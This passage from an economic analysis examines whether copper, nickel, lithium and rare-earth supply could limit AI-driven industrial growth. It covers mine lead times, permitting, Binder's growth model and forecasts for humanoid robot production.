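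Companies have been finding less new copper. S&P Global counts 120 million tonnes in deposits found between 2010 and 2020, compared with 389 million in the previous decade. Part of this gap may close as estimates for the newer deposits rise, because companies often need years of drilling to learn how big a deposit is. Companies are also spending less on exploration. Their copper exploration budgets fell from $6.6 billion in 2012 to $3.3 billion in 2025, and about 40% of that goes to exploring around existing mines. Exploration of this kind accounts for most of the 400 million tonnes that the industry has added to reserves and resources since 2005.

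Better methods of finding deposits would therefore matter little in the first years of an industrial explosion. Companies already know of far more copper than they could mine in a decade, and their immediate problem is turning known deposits into mines.

Robots could speed up the drilling this requires. Suppose a deposit needs 300 holes and each takes a rig three weeks. One rig would need 17 years, but 50 rigs could finish in 18 weeks. The real saving would be smaller, because geologists use the results of the first holes to decide where to drill next. A well-equipped company might still finish in about a year.

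Engineers then study how to mine the ore, what the mine would cost and what damage it would do. AI could do the calculations and write the reports in days, but it would need measurements that take longer. Laboratories may leach ore samples for months to see how much copper comes out. Regulators usually want at least a year of data on water and wildlife, because both change with the seasons. Most of this work can happen while drilling continues.

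Next, the owner has to raise the money and decide to build, which takes between one and three years on average. Almost all of this delay is commercial, so it could shrink to a few months if copper were scarce and robot makers were willing to pay in advance. Lenders would still worry that the price might collapse before the mine opened, as it did for Molycorp.

Construction already takes only a little over two years on average, and Chinese companies have built lithium and nickel projects in one to two. Robots could work around the clock and relieve shortages of skilled labour, though many remote sites already run day and night. Grinding mills and large transformers can take more than a year to arrive, so faster construction would also require equipment factories to expand. Deep mines have a longer minimum construction time, because crews must sink a shaft before they can dig the tunnels under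 the ore. A growing share of new copper mines are deep. The ore at the Resolution copper project in Arizona is more than a kilometre down, and S&P expects construction there to take longer than usual.

S&P's lead times don't include the ramp-up to full output, when operators adjust the grinding and chemicals to the actual ore and find out which parts break. AI could diagnose problems faster, but some appear only after the plant has run for a while.

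The last column of this table is a rough judgement of what would be possible for a shallow deposit, given capable robots, plenty of money and a government that wants the mine built quickly.

| Stage | Usual time now | What would still take time | Possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling a known deposit | several years | each round of holes depends on the last | 1 year |
| Studies | several years | ore tests, seasonal data | 6 months more |
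| Permits | 2 to 10 years | public consent, lawsuits | alongside the studies |
| Financing and decision | 1 to 3 years | confidence in future prices | alongside the studies |
| Construction | 2 to 4 years | heavy equipment, deep shafts | 1 to 1.5 years |
| Reaching full output | 1 to 2 years | faults that appear only in use | 6 months |

These add up to three or three and a half years, compared with five for the Kakula mine, one of the fastest on record. Kakula was an unusually rich deposit beside one its owner was already developing, so most human-built mines could not match its speed. If the drilling and studies were already complete, a robot-built mine might reach full output in about two years.

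### Permits and local opposition

Permitting took around two years in Canada and Australia and seven to ten in the United States, according to S&P's 2023 study. The permitting work is mostly reading, measuring and writing, which AI could do quickly. Much of the remaining time goes to disagreements over whether the mine should be built.

The clearest example is Resolution, a copper project whose deposit was found in 1995. The deposit could be one of the largest sources of copper in the United States, but Native American tribes hold the land above it sacred. Opponents delayed a land exchange in court until March 2026, when the project also received approval for its federal environmental impact statement. It still needs state permits for water, air and mine waste. Rio Tinto, which leads the project, now says production may not begin until the mid-2030s, about 40 years after the discovery.

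Governments can also revoke their approval. Ecuador licensed the Loma Larga gold project in June 2025 and revoked the licence four months later, after farmers and Indigenous groups protested that the mine would threaten their water. Peru revoked the permit for the Tía María copper project in April 2026 and restored it 11 days later, according to *Acid test* (2026), an article in the trade publication Mining.com.

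Many governments have tried to speed up permitting. A 2023 US law generally limits the preparation of environmental impact statements to two years. The EU's 2024 Critical Raw Materials Act limits permitting for strategic mines to 27 months. In May 2025, the US Interior Department approved the reopening of the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah under an emergency procedure that took no more than two weeks.

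There is little evidence yet that these reforms produce metal sooner. Manalo finds reforms in many major mining countries over the past three to four years, but does not estimate how much time they saved. Most mines that benefited would still be under construction, so the averages can't show an effect yet. Officials finished the Velvet-Wood review very quickly, but it was an old mine, and reopening it disturbed little new land.

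An older reform shows that long delays can follow a fast permit. Michigan approved the Eagle mine in 2007 under a new state law, just over a year after the feasibility study, but the mine did not open until 2014. In the meantime, opponents fought the permit in court, and the owner postponed construction during the financial crisis. Faster approval could have saved at most one of the 12 years it took to bring the mine into production.

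Robots might make local opposition stronger. Companies often win support for a mine by promising jobs, and a fully automated mine would offer very few. The owners could share profits with residents instead, which they could easily afford if the copper price were high. That might persuade people who object to traffic or dust, but not those who consider the land sacred.

### How much copper could arrive

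In its supply projection, S&P Global counts financed and approved projects at 90% to 100% of their planned output, probable projects at 65% and possible ones at 40%. It projects that mine output will rise from about 23 million tonnes in 2025 to 27 million in 2030, then fall to 22 million by 2040 as old mines run out of ore. About half of the new production comes from expansions.

The 2030 figure is 17% above the 2025 level, only slightly more than the 13% that ordinary growth of 2.5% a year would produce. The figures fall later because few companies have announced projects for the late 2030s, so the fall is not really a prediction. A price shock would lead companies to propose more projects.

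Today's mines will produce about 17 million tonnes of the forecast 2040 total, so the weighted projects contribute about 5 million. Since the forecast counts at least 40% of each project's planned output, their combined planned output cannot exceed 12.5 million tonnes. Opening all of them would therefore add at most 7.5 million tonnes to the forecast. The table uses this limit for the tenth year. The other two figures for a rush to build are rougher guesses, which assume human crews and today's permits.

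| Years after 2025 | Extra mine output per year, current plans | Extra mine output per year, with a rush to build |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 million t | 2 to 3 million t |
| 5 | 4 million t | 5 to 6 million t |
| 10 | 1.5 million t | up to 9 million t |

The ten-year limit is consistent with past experience. Output rose by a third in the ten years after 2006, and the same percentage rise from today's level would add 7.6 million tonnes.

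In the first two years, the extra copper would have to come from existing mines and projects near completion. AI could help, because mines can use new software without a new permit. Mills commonly recover 85% to 90% of the copper in their ore. Raising recovery by two percentage points at every mill would add about 400,000 tonnes a year. S&P Global expects mines to lose 4% to 6% of their output every year to accidents, strikes and breakdowns. Halving those losses through better maintenance and planning would add roughly another 600,000 tonnes.

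The market in 2026 shows how easily such gains could disappear. Disruptions cut supply by 1.5 million tonnes in 2025, and the Grasberg mine may not fully recover until 2028, according to *Acid test*. Producers use sulphuric acid to dissolve more than 15% of the world's mined copper from its ore. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz and a Chinese ban on acid exports left some producers with only 30 to 60 days of acid.

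Smelters would be less of a problem. Companies added 8 million tonnes of smelting capacity over the past ten years, while production of copper concentrate grew by only 3 million tonnes. Smelters outside China now run at less than 70% of capacity. The growth in smelting capacity also suggests that building large plants is not what slows copper supply, at least where companies can choose the site. Local breakdowns still matter. *Copper supply gap* (Allen, 2026) describes how Zambia had to let miners export more than 270,000 tonnes of concentrate because its own smelters were under repair. Allen runs a company developing an alternative to smelting.

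Scrap supply could increase within the same two years. Discarded products contained 8.4 million tonnes of copper in 2025, and recyclers recovered about half of it. If they recovered two-thirds, the share that S&P Global expects by 2040, they would supply another 1.4 million tonnes a year. Stocks would help only briefly, since the 450,000 tonnes that the United States had accumulated by the end of 2025 would last the world about six days.

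Mines and scrap together could therefore supply perhaps 4 million extra tonnes of copper a year by the end of the second year, about 14% of current use. Doubling copper use in machinery, power systems and data centres would take 14 million extra tonnes a year.

Robots could increase supply much more from the third year onwards. Projects with finished studies could open in about two years, so most of the announced projects, now scheduled to open over fifteen years, could be operating within five. But they would add at most 12.5 million tonnes a year, before subtracting the fall in output from older mines. Further growth would have to come from deposits that no company has yet planned to mine, which would need about another three years even on the fast schedule.

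## Putting mining into a model of an automated economy

Mines respond slowly to demand, but the economy spends little of its output on them, so it isn't obvious how much they would slow growth. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) estimates this with a model in which mines, factories and power plants supply one another. In the model, a fully automated economy has a maximum growth rate of 0.79 a year, which means doubling in ten and a half months. Poorer ore lowers that rate by only about 0.02, an estimate that includes the extra cost of metal but not the wait for new mines.

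### How the model works

The model uses US data for 398 industries. Three tables of numbers describe how each industry produces a dollar of output a year:

- A lists the goods it uses up, such as the electricity that goes into aluminium.
- B lists the buildings and equipment it must own.
- D lists how much of that capital it has to replace each year because of wear.

If people consumed nothing, industry would put all its output, x, to one of these three uses:

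x = Ax + Dx + B × (yearly increase in x)

Suppose every industry grows at the same rate g. The yearly increase in x is then gx, and the equation becomes:

(I − A − D)⁻¹ B x = (1/g) x

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The matrix on the left rescales x without changing the proportions between industries, so x is called an eigenvector of that matrix, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Only one eigenvector has positive output in every industry. It gives the mix of industries that grows fastest, and its eigenvalue is 1 divided by the maximum growth rate.

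A two-industry example shows why mining has so little effect. Suppose that making $1 of machines a year takes $1 of machines in the factory and $0.02 of metal a year, and that mining $1 of metal a year takes $2 of machines at the mine. The economy then needs $1.04 of machines for each $1 of machines it makes a year. If nothing wears out and owners reinvest everything, it grows at 1/1.04, or 0.96 a year. Doubling the machines needed at the mines lowers growth only to 0.93, while doubling those needed in the factories lowers it to 0.49.

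In the full model, the result depends heavily on how many hours a week factories run:

| Use of existing plants | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Full capacity within today's shifts | 0.72 | 0.97 years |
| Day and night, with normal maintenance ("emergency") | 0.79 | 0.88 years |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.26 | 0.55 years |

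These rates include the cost of replacing workers with data centres and $30,000 robots. If both cost ten times as much, growth in the emergency case would be 0.46. Binder also ran a coarser version of the model, with free labour and today's working hours, for other rich countries. The rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are distorted. The result therefore isn't peculiar to the United States.

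In the model's fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is today, and primary metals' share is 11 times. The model therefore allows for the large increase in metal production that rapid growth would need, but it leaves open whether miners could deliver that increase on time.

### The cost of poorer ore

Miners tend to dig the best ore first. Binder assumes that the capital needed to mine a tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore grade, since a mine with half the grade must process twice the rock. Smelting costs stay the same, because mills turn both rich and poor ore into a similar concentrate. Fizaine and Court (2015) found a weaker relationship than Binder assumes across 34 metals when they counted the energy used in the whole supply chain. Koppelaar and Koppelaar (2016) found one stronger than Binder's for mining and milling alone, because poorer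 ore also needs finer grinding.

To estimate how far ore grades would fall, Binder assumes that nearly all of the roughly 800 million tonnes of copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's capital would mean mining about as much again. Miners would then be working ore with about 0.37% copper, compared with 0.5% today. The grade would be 0.25% in an economy five times as large as today's and 0.15% in one ten times as large.

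The table shows how many times as much mining capital a tonne of each metal would need:

| Metal | Economy 2 times today's | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Rare earths (for dysprosium) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Nickel does slightly worse than copper because so little of it is in rich deposits. The richest tenth of nickel ore holds only 1.7% of the metal, compared with 15% to 20% for iron and zinc. The rare earth figures reflect the cost of mining and processing all the other rare earths found with dysprosium.

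Binder then put higher mining costs into the model. Starting from 0.79, growth falls to these rates:

| Mines affected | 2 times the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

For the first several doublings of the economy, Binder expects a factor of 2 to 3 for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, and about 1.5 for other ores. Binder estimates the combined loss at 0.02 a year. The two metal rows alone imply a loss closer to 0.01.

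The table also shows that these mines hold little of the economy's capital. Multiplying the capital in copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines by 20 lowers growth by about 5%. The added capital, 19 times the original amount, must therefore equal about 5% of all the capital in the economy, so the mines originally held about 0.25%. The same calculation gives about 1.2% for the other metal ores.

In the model, oil limits growth much more than metal does. Binder estimates that building an economy five times as large would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels of oil, about twice what remains. Growth would be 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage at the costs expected in 2030, and 0.50 with nuclear power. Giving up fossil fuels would therefore slow growth at least fourteen times as much as poorer ore would. It would also increase demand for the minerals in batteries and power lines.

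### Where the cost estimates stop working

The copper estimates become less secure as the economy grows. An economy five times today's size would need about 3.2 billion tonnes of new copper, but identified resources are only 2.1 billion, so miners would have to find about 1.1 billion more. Geologists think 5 to 6 billion tonnes exist in total, including undiscovered deposits. An economy ten times today's size would need 7.2 billion tonnes of new copper, which exceeds that total, so it would have to use less copper per machine or find a new kind of source.

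Technology sets another limit. Conventional mills stop being practical at about 0.2% copper, yet the 3.3-fold cost for an economy ten times today's size assumes ore of 0.15%. At around 0.1%, miners may hit what the geologist Brian Skinner in 1976 called the mineralogical barrier. Below that grade, most copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of in separate mineral grains that a mill can pick out. Extracting them means breaking down the rock chemically, which would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Nickel, cobalt, zinc and other scarce metals have a similar barrier, but iron and aluminium don't.

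If the capital needed for copper, nickel, lead and zinc rose as steeply as the energy, the same arithmetic as before implies that a hundredfold increase would lower growth from 0.79 to about 0.63, and a thousandfold increase would lower it to about 0.2. Because mining is a small share of the economy, a tripling of its costs would have little effect on growth, but the worst case beyond the barrier would reduce growth substantially. Manufacturers would probably have replaced copper with aluminium in many uses before costs rose that far.

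Mining the seabed could postpone the problem for some metals. Potato-sized lumps of metal ore, called polymetallic nodules, cover parts of the ocean floor at depths of 4 to 6 km. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an estimate of 21 billion tonnes of nodules for one region of the Pacific, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. They contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, twice the reserves on land, and 50 million tonnes of cobalt, more than four times the reserves on land. Their 230 million tonnes of copper would last only ten years at today's rate of mining.

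These figures imply grades of about 1.3% nickel and 1.1% copper, so the nodules are richer in copper than the average ore on land. Collecting them requires no drilling or blasting, since vehicles can vacuum them off the seabed and pump them to a ship. Binder leaves them out of the cost estimates, which makes those estimates more conservative for nickel and cobalt.

Nodules also contain metals in different proportions from those that miners now produce. Using nodules alone to double the world's nickel output would require lifting about 300 million tonnes of them a year. That would also yield 3.2 million tonnes of copper, along with more than twice as much cobalt and four times as much manganese as miners now produce. No company was mining the seabed commercially as of 2025. The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining in international waters, had not finished its rules, and Binder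 considers this a greater obstacle than the engineering.

### Getting from today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine factories. Binder modelled the shift between them and found that energy output would double in about four years and double again in another two. Energy is a useful measure of the whole economy because every industry needs it and power plants take a lot of capital to build.

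The four-year figure assumes that plants run day and night and that people go on consuming as much as they do now. If new plants could start running the moment someone paid for them, energy output would double in 2.4 years. An average wait of about four to six months raises that to four years. If the economy also invested no more than half of its output, the first doubling would take 4.3 years with a six-month wait. With a one-year wait and only 30% of output invested, it would take nearly seven years.

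Machinery and primary metals grow much faster than energy in this model and double within months. That growth is hard to reconcile with the copper supply, which mines and scrap together could perhaps increase by 14% by the end of the second year. The difference arises partly because Binder reduced the 398 industries to 71 to make the calculation manageable, and at that level the US tables combine copper mines with gravel quarries. A quarry can expand in months, so the model can't represent a shortage of copper alone.

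The model also covers only the United States. A single country that automated first could buy copper from the rest of the world, as China did in the 2000s, and might manage a first doubling that way, but the world as a whole has no outside supplier.

### A delay is not a higher cost

In a slow-growing economy, the difference between a delay and a higher cost hardly matters, because waiting a year for a mine to open costs only a few per cent in interest. But in an economy that doubles every year, $1 spent on a mine three years before it opens could have grown to $8 elsewhere by the time it opens.

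Binder's model does include construction delays. The table shows the effect if only buildings and other structures take time:

| Average wait for structures | Maximum growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| 3 months | 0.73 |
| 6 months | 0.68 |
| 1 year | 0.60 |
| 2 years | 0.49 |

A six-month delay reduces growth five times as much as poorer ore does. Binder considers six months realistic for structures and one month for equipment. With these delays, and if all mining and drilling needs twice as much capital, the economy grows at a rate of 0.59 a year, doubling every 1.2 years. If people then consumed the share of output that is optimal in a standard economic model of saving, the rate would fall to 0.32.

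The assumed waits are shorter than construction times because builders spread their spending over the project. If they spend evenly over a one-year project, the average dollar is spent six months before the project is finished. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so six months is a reasonable average wait for factories that robots build.

The calculation gives every structure the same wait, whether it belongs to a bakery or a copper mine, and that wait is much less reasonable for mines. A later version of the model gives each industry its own delays, including extra time for mines to start up, but it still leaves out two of the main causes of waiting. It counts only the time needed to make a machine, so a large transformer takes three months in the model even if customers now wait years for one. It also assumes that capable AI removes all regulatory and administrative time.

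Leaving out queues makes sense for an economy that has been growing fast for a while, since manufacturers would have built enough factories to clear them. In the first few years, though, the queues would still exist, and every industry would be joining them at once. The assumption about regulation is harder to defend for mines, where local opposition causes much of the delay.

### A simple model of slow mines

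A small extension shows how much a longer wait for mines alone would matter. It is an illustration and not part of Binder's model.

Let r be the maximum growth rate without delays. An economy with capital K can then add rK of new capital each year. Suppose that a share s of its capital is in mines, which companies must pay for T years before they open, and that everything else starts work at once. To grow at rate g, the economy has to do two things each year:

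- It adds g(1 − s)K of ordinary capital, which it can use immediately.
- It pays for mines that will open in T years. The economy will by then be exp(gT) times as large, so these mines cost gsK × exp(gT).

Together these must equal rK. Dividing both sides by rK gives:

(g/r)[(1 − s) + s·exp(gT)] = 1

Binder estimates that mining makes up roughly 4% of the supply chain for investment, and the effects of higher costs on growth suggest that all mining except oil and gas has a similar share of capital. With r = 0.79, s = 0.04 and a wait of four years, g is about 0.58 and the economy doubles in 1.2 years. If the wait is instead 17.9 years, S&P Global's average time from discovery to production for recent mines, g falls to about 0.23 and the economy doubles in 3.0 years.

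The table gives doubling times in years for other waits and for the smaller shares of capital held by metal mines. With no wait, the economy doubles in 0.88 years.

| Wait for mines | All mining except oil and gas (4%) | All metal mines (1.4%) | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines (0.25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 2 years | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 4 years | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
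| 8 years | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 17.9 years | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Mining holds a small share of capital, so waits of up to two years have little effect on the economy's doubling time. But the penalty for waiting grows exponentially with the length of the wait, so a long enough wait has a large effect however small the share. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines hold only a sixteenth as much capital as all non-oil mining, but an 18-year wait for them alone would still more than double the doubling time.

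Better technology outside mining wouldn't help much either if mines took a long time to open. Binder expects growth to be considerably faster once companies redesign production for robots. If r rose from 0.79 to 1.5, growth would increase from 0.58 to 0.79 with a four-year wait for all non-oil mining, but only from 0.23 to 0.27 with a 17.9-year wait. An economy with the longer wait would gain far more from opening mines sooner, since cutting the wait to four years would raise growth to 0.58 even if r stayed at 0.79.

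### Why the illustration is too pessimistic and too optimistic

The 17.9-year case greatly overstates the drag because it assumes that companies pay for the whole mine when they discover the deposit, but they spend most of the money during construction. If human crews take three years to build a mine and the spending is spread evenly over that time, the average dollar is spent a year and a half before the mine opens, and the economy doubles in 0.95 years.

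Early spending still matters out of proportion to its size. Suppose a company spends 5% of a mine's cost on drilling and studies ten years before the mine opens, and the other 95% a year and a half before. With the 4% share, the economy then doubles every 1.3 years. At that rate it grows more than 200-fold in ten years, so today's drilling would have to prepare for the mines of an economy that size. In the first years, though, companies could use deposits they have already drilled and avoid most of this early spending.

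The illustration is too optimistic about how growth begins. It assumes that the economy has been growing at the same rate for a long time, and that investors who foresaw this year's demand started the mines opening now T years ago. With a four-year wait and a growth rate of 0.58, builders would need about nine times today's mine capacity under construction at the start. The mines now under construction would raise copper output by only about a sixth by 2030. Until new projects open, the economy has to rely on existing mines, scrap and substitutes, whatever growth rate it might reach later.

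Permits tie up little money, so a long permitting process would cost the economy almost nothing if companies applied early enough. But at a growth rate of 0.58, a company that needed eight years to get a permit would have to apply now for mines to supply an economy 100 times as large as today's. Regulators are unlikely to approve that many mines for customers who don't yet exist.

The formula also treats metal as essential to the economy. If manufacturers could use other materials instead of copper while they waited, the delay would harm them less. The formula leaves out depleted mines, which companies would also have to start replacing years ahead.

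### The replies from Binder and Davidson

Binder and Davidson have both answered objections of this kind. When a reader suggested that slow growth in chip production might hold back everything else, Binder, commenting as djbinder, replied that an economy can make up for longer lead times by making the industry larger. Binder also distinguished between how fast today's economy could grow and how fast an economy already arranged for growth could grow. The reply was about chips, but it applies equally to mines. It is a good answer for an economy already arranged for growth, but it doesn't address the years it takes to get there.

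Davidson made a similar argument about mines in the discussion of Forethought's research note. A commenter had objected that mines take much longer to develop than the note's doubling times. Davidson replied that companies could build more mines at the same time, enough to multiply capacity by eight in the three years it takes to build one. That eightfold increase is exp(gT) in the formula, so the reply is correct if someone orders the mines three years before their output is needed.

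The commenter also asked who would finance the mines if AI drove up interest rates. In an economy that reinvests everything, the interest rate equals the growth rate, so at 0.58 a year, a dollar invested in a mine would have to return about ten dollars if the payoff took four years. Robot makers could afford metal at the prices this would require, but lenders would have to expect the boom before it happened in order to finance the mines.

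Davidson's other reply was that the note's doubling time already includes resource costs, since it is calculated from the value that all manufacturing capital now produces. This argument holds only for average costs at today's rate of expansion, because manufacturers in the data buy their metal from mines that others built years before.

Another critic in the same discussion raised a different kind of limit, citing studies in which solar panels take one to four years to produce as much energy as it took to make them. The critic argued that a solar-powered factory couldn't copy itself faster than that. Another commenter replied that this limit applies to present panels and isn't a law of nature, since some plants double their mass within days. The objection has some force for present technology, and it is consistent with Binder's own result that the solar economy with batteries, at a growth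 rate of 0.45, doubles in about a year and a half.

Davidson and Hadshar also argue that the human body shows a capable worker can be made of carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and other abundant elements, so energy would eventually limit the number of robots before minerals did. They concede that minerals could still be a bottleneck before then. The first billion robots will need motors, and there is no known way to grow those from abundant elements.

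### Does history show that resources won't matter?

Davidson also defended the note's argument that growth has always overcome shortages, and said that sceptics should explain why that would change. One commenter replied that humanity spent most of its history at the limit of what its land could feed, and would probably have grown much faster with unlimited good land. The commenter also estimated that the world economy has grown by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 in the past 10,000 years. On that record, it would be surprising if resources became a bottleneck during the next tenfold increase, but less surprising during the next thousandfold one. This is a sensible way to think about how large the economy could eventually become, but it is little help in estimating how long shortages could delay growth.

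Davidson then argued more precisely that if raw materials were a tight bottleneck, people would spend most of their income on getting more of them, but they spend only a small share. In standard models, a small increase in a material raises output in proportion to that share. If copper is 0.2% of output, 1% more copper raises output by 0.002%. Binder uses the same logic to argue that mining is too small to hold back growth.

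The trouble is that the share predicts only the effect of small changes. For large ones, the result depends on how easily other things can replace copper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the ratio of copper to other inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose everything else in the economy quadruples while the supply of copper stays fixed. With a constant σ, total output rises by this factor:

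output multiple = (0.998 × 4^ρ + 0.002)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

| Elasticity of substitution | Output multiple | Share of all spending that goes to copper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.98 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | almost 100% |

At an elasticity of 0.3 or more, the economy nearly quadruples without any extra copper, so Davidson and Binder are right to ignore copper. At 0.1, output only doubles, even though copper started as 0.2% of the economy. Davidson accepts that raw materials are probably harder to replace than the simplest models assume, but expects a growing economy to spend more on mining and get more metal.

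The best clue to the short-run figure comes from the 2000s, when US copper use fell by 12% in five years as the price quadrupled. That implies an elasticity of about 0.1, and some of that fall came from factories moving abroad. The last row therefore isn't far-fetched for the first few years, but it can't be taken literally, because buyers would turn to scrap and aluminium long before they spent nearly all their income on copper. Each year, copper would become easier to replace and more new mines would open, so copper would constrain the economy most at the start of the boom.

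## The full test applied to three forecasts

Limited mineral supply would slightly raise the cost of building ten million humanoid robots a year. It would raise the cost of building a billion robots by 2040 somewhat more, mainly because of rare earths. It would probably also delay an economy that doubles its energy output in four years, by about two years if robots build the copper mines and nearly ten if people do.

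### Inputs for all three cases

Each calculation starts from output in 2025, or 2024 for rare earths. Other buyers will want more metal too. The IEA expects that by 2040, under today's policies, demand will rise about 25% for copper, 50% to 90% for nickel and rare earths, and more than threefold for lithium. The table shows these figures as yearly rates, using 70% for nickel and rare earths.

| Metal | Ordinary demand growth per year | Elasticity of supply over about 5 years | Elasticity over 15 years |
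|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1.5% | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Nickel | 3.6% | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Lithium | 7.6% | 0.3 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.0 |
| Rare earths | 3.6% | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

Most of the low elasticities come from past booms, and most of the high ones come from econometric studies such as the one by Boer and colleagues. The rare earth figures are assumptions.

The price multiples again come from (m ÷ g)^(1/e), where m is the growth in the metal needed, g is the growth in supply at an unchanged price and e is the elasticity of supply. Here g equals ordinary demand growth. This assumption about supply is generous for copper, because the IEA projects that planned mines will fall 25% short of requirements in 2035.

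### Ten million humanoids a year by the end of 2030

Ordinary growth would raise NdPr supply from 87,000 tonnes to about 104,000 in 2030. Ten million robots with 0.92 kg each would need another 9,200 tonnes, so total supply must grow by 5.4% a year. China's quota for light rare earths grew faster, by about 16% a year from 2018 to 2024. The robots raise the 2030 requirement by 8.9%, which multiplies the price by 1.2 at a supply elasticity of 0.5 and by 2.3 at 0.1.

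Dysprosium and terbium give similar results. At the low elasticity, the higher prices of all these metals add about $270 to a $30,000 robot, or less than 1%.

The robots' demand for the other three metals is tiny. They need 80,000 tonnes of copper, while current plans would add 4 million tonnes of yearly mine output by 2030. The 15,000 tonnes of nickel they need is less than a tenth of the nickel surplus in the first nine months of 2025, and the 3,000 tonnes of lithium is about a ninth of that year's lithium surplus.

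Robot makers would probably run short of gears first. Denain and Rivière note that highly dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in a robot. They calculate that extending the present trend would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031, though they consider that highly speculative. If factories built that many in one year, they would need 69,000 tonnes of NdPr, or 79% of current supply. Almost all of that demand would appear in the final two years, so miners who waited to see it would respond too late.

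### One billion humanoids in use by 2040

The billion robots are a stock. S&P Global's scenario implies production of 205 million a year in 2040, roughly what doubling the stock every three years would require.

Those 205 million robots need 1.6 million tonnes of copper. Ordinary demand growth needs another 5.8 million tonnes of yearly mine output, for a total of 7.4 million. If every announced project opened, mine output would rise by 6.5 million tonnes after allowing for the decline of older mines, and better recycling could add 1.4 million. The combined 7.9 million tonnes would be just enough, but some projects will surely fail, so prices would have to rise enough to prompt others. Using less copper in buildings could save about 5% of total demand, slightly more than the robots need.

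Money should not be the obstacle. *Acid test* reports an IEA estimate that copper mining and refining need roughly $310 billion of investment through 2040. Selling 205 million robots at $30,000 each would bring in about $6.2 trillion in 2040 alone.

The robots would need about 310,000 tonnes of nickel, less than Indonesia added in an average year between 2020 and 2025. At the low elasticity, this demand would raise the nickel price by 7%. Government policy has had a larger effect. According to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Indonesia announces significantly lower nickel RKAB quotas* (2026), the price rose by about a fifth between mid-December 2025 and 11 February 2026, largely because traders expected lower quotas.

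Lithium is similar. The robots need 62,000 tonnes, which adds about 7% to ordinary demand in 2040. Forecasts of the lithium market change by that much within a year. The IEA's 2025 outlook projected a 40% shortfall for 2035, according to BEST Magazine's *Lithium and copper supply below demand, Global Critical Minerals Outlook reports*. The IEA's 2026 outlook reduced this to 32%.

Demand for rare earths would be much harder to meet. With today's motors, the robots need 189,000 tonnes of NdPr, more than twice current supply. Total supply would have to grow by 9.4% a year for 15 years. China's mine output has grown faster than that, but only for six years. The price would rise 2.5-fold at a supply elasticity of 0.9 and 61-fold at 0.2.

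Robot makers would redesign their motors long before they paid 61 times today's price. Higher gear ratios and ferrite magnets could cut the NdPr in each robot to about 0.17 kg. The robots would then need 35,000 tonnes of NdPr, and its price would rise 1.3-fold to 2.9-fold. The same changes would cut the heavy rare earths needed from 11,700 to about 2,200 tonnes. The redesigned robots would also perform worse.

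### Energy output that doubles in four years

In this case, the use of every metal doubles along with energy output, growing 19% a year. After that, it doubles every one to two years. Doubling every year is a continuous growth rate of about 0.69, close to the maximum of 0.68 a year in a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that leaves out consumption.

Copper use would have to rise from 28 to 56 million tonnes a year, much faster than the ten-year record of 11% a year. Suppose that robots opened every announced project within five years. The extra yearly supply in the fifth year, in millions of tonnes, would be:

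12.5 (new projects) − 2 (decline of older mines) + 1 (better recovery and fewer breakdowns) + 1.4 (scrap) = 12.9

Total supply would then be about 41 million tonnes, 46% more than today. Copper output also wouldn't double in an estimate based on elasticities. With a demand elasticity of −0.3, output in the fourth year would be 24% higher than today at a supply elasticity of 0.1 and 71% higher at 0.9.

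Buyers can make up some of the difference. A 12% saving, as in the United States in the 2000s, would reduce the requirement from 56 to 49 million tonnes. Lithium output and Indonesian nickel output each grew by about 28% a year from 2020 to 2025. If copper supply grew by 28% a year after the fifth year, it would reach 49 million tonnes after another nine months, so the first doubling would come nearly two years late. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every announced project succeeds.

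Lithium output could probably double on time. It grew by 31% in 2025, and Mining Technology's *Various project ramp-ups set to boost global lithium output in 2026* (2026) forecasts another 15% in 2026, even though nobody is planning for an industrial explosion.

For nickel, the answer depends on Indonesia. World output grew by 9% a year from 2020 to 2025, and at that rate it would double in eight years. If Indonesia repeated its growth of 28% a year, world output would double in under four years. Stewart notes that steelmakers can also replace some standard stainless steel with low-nickel grades.

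Rare earth use would more than double, because robots add to the demand from everything else. In Binder's model, about 20 million robots are in use by the fourth year, which implies production of roughly 10 million that year. If China's light rare earth quota grew at its past rate, NdPr supply would be 11 months late. Redesigned robots and cars without magnets would shorten the delay to about four months. Heavy rare earth supply could keep up only if China raised its quota for the southern clays or Myanmar mined much more.

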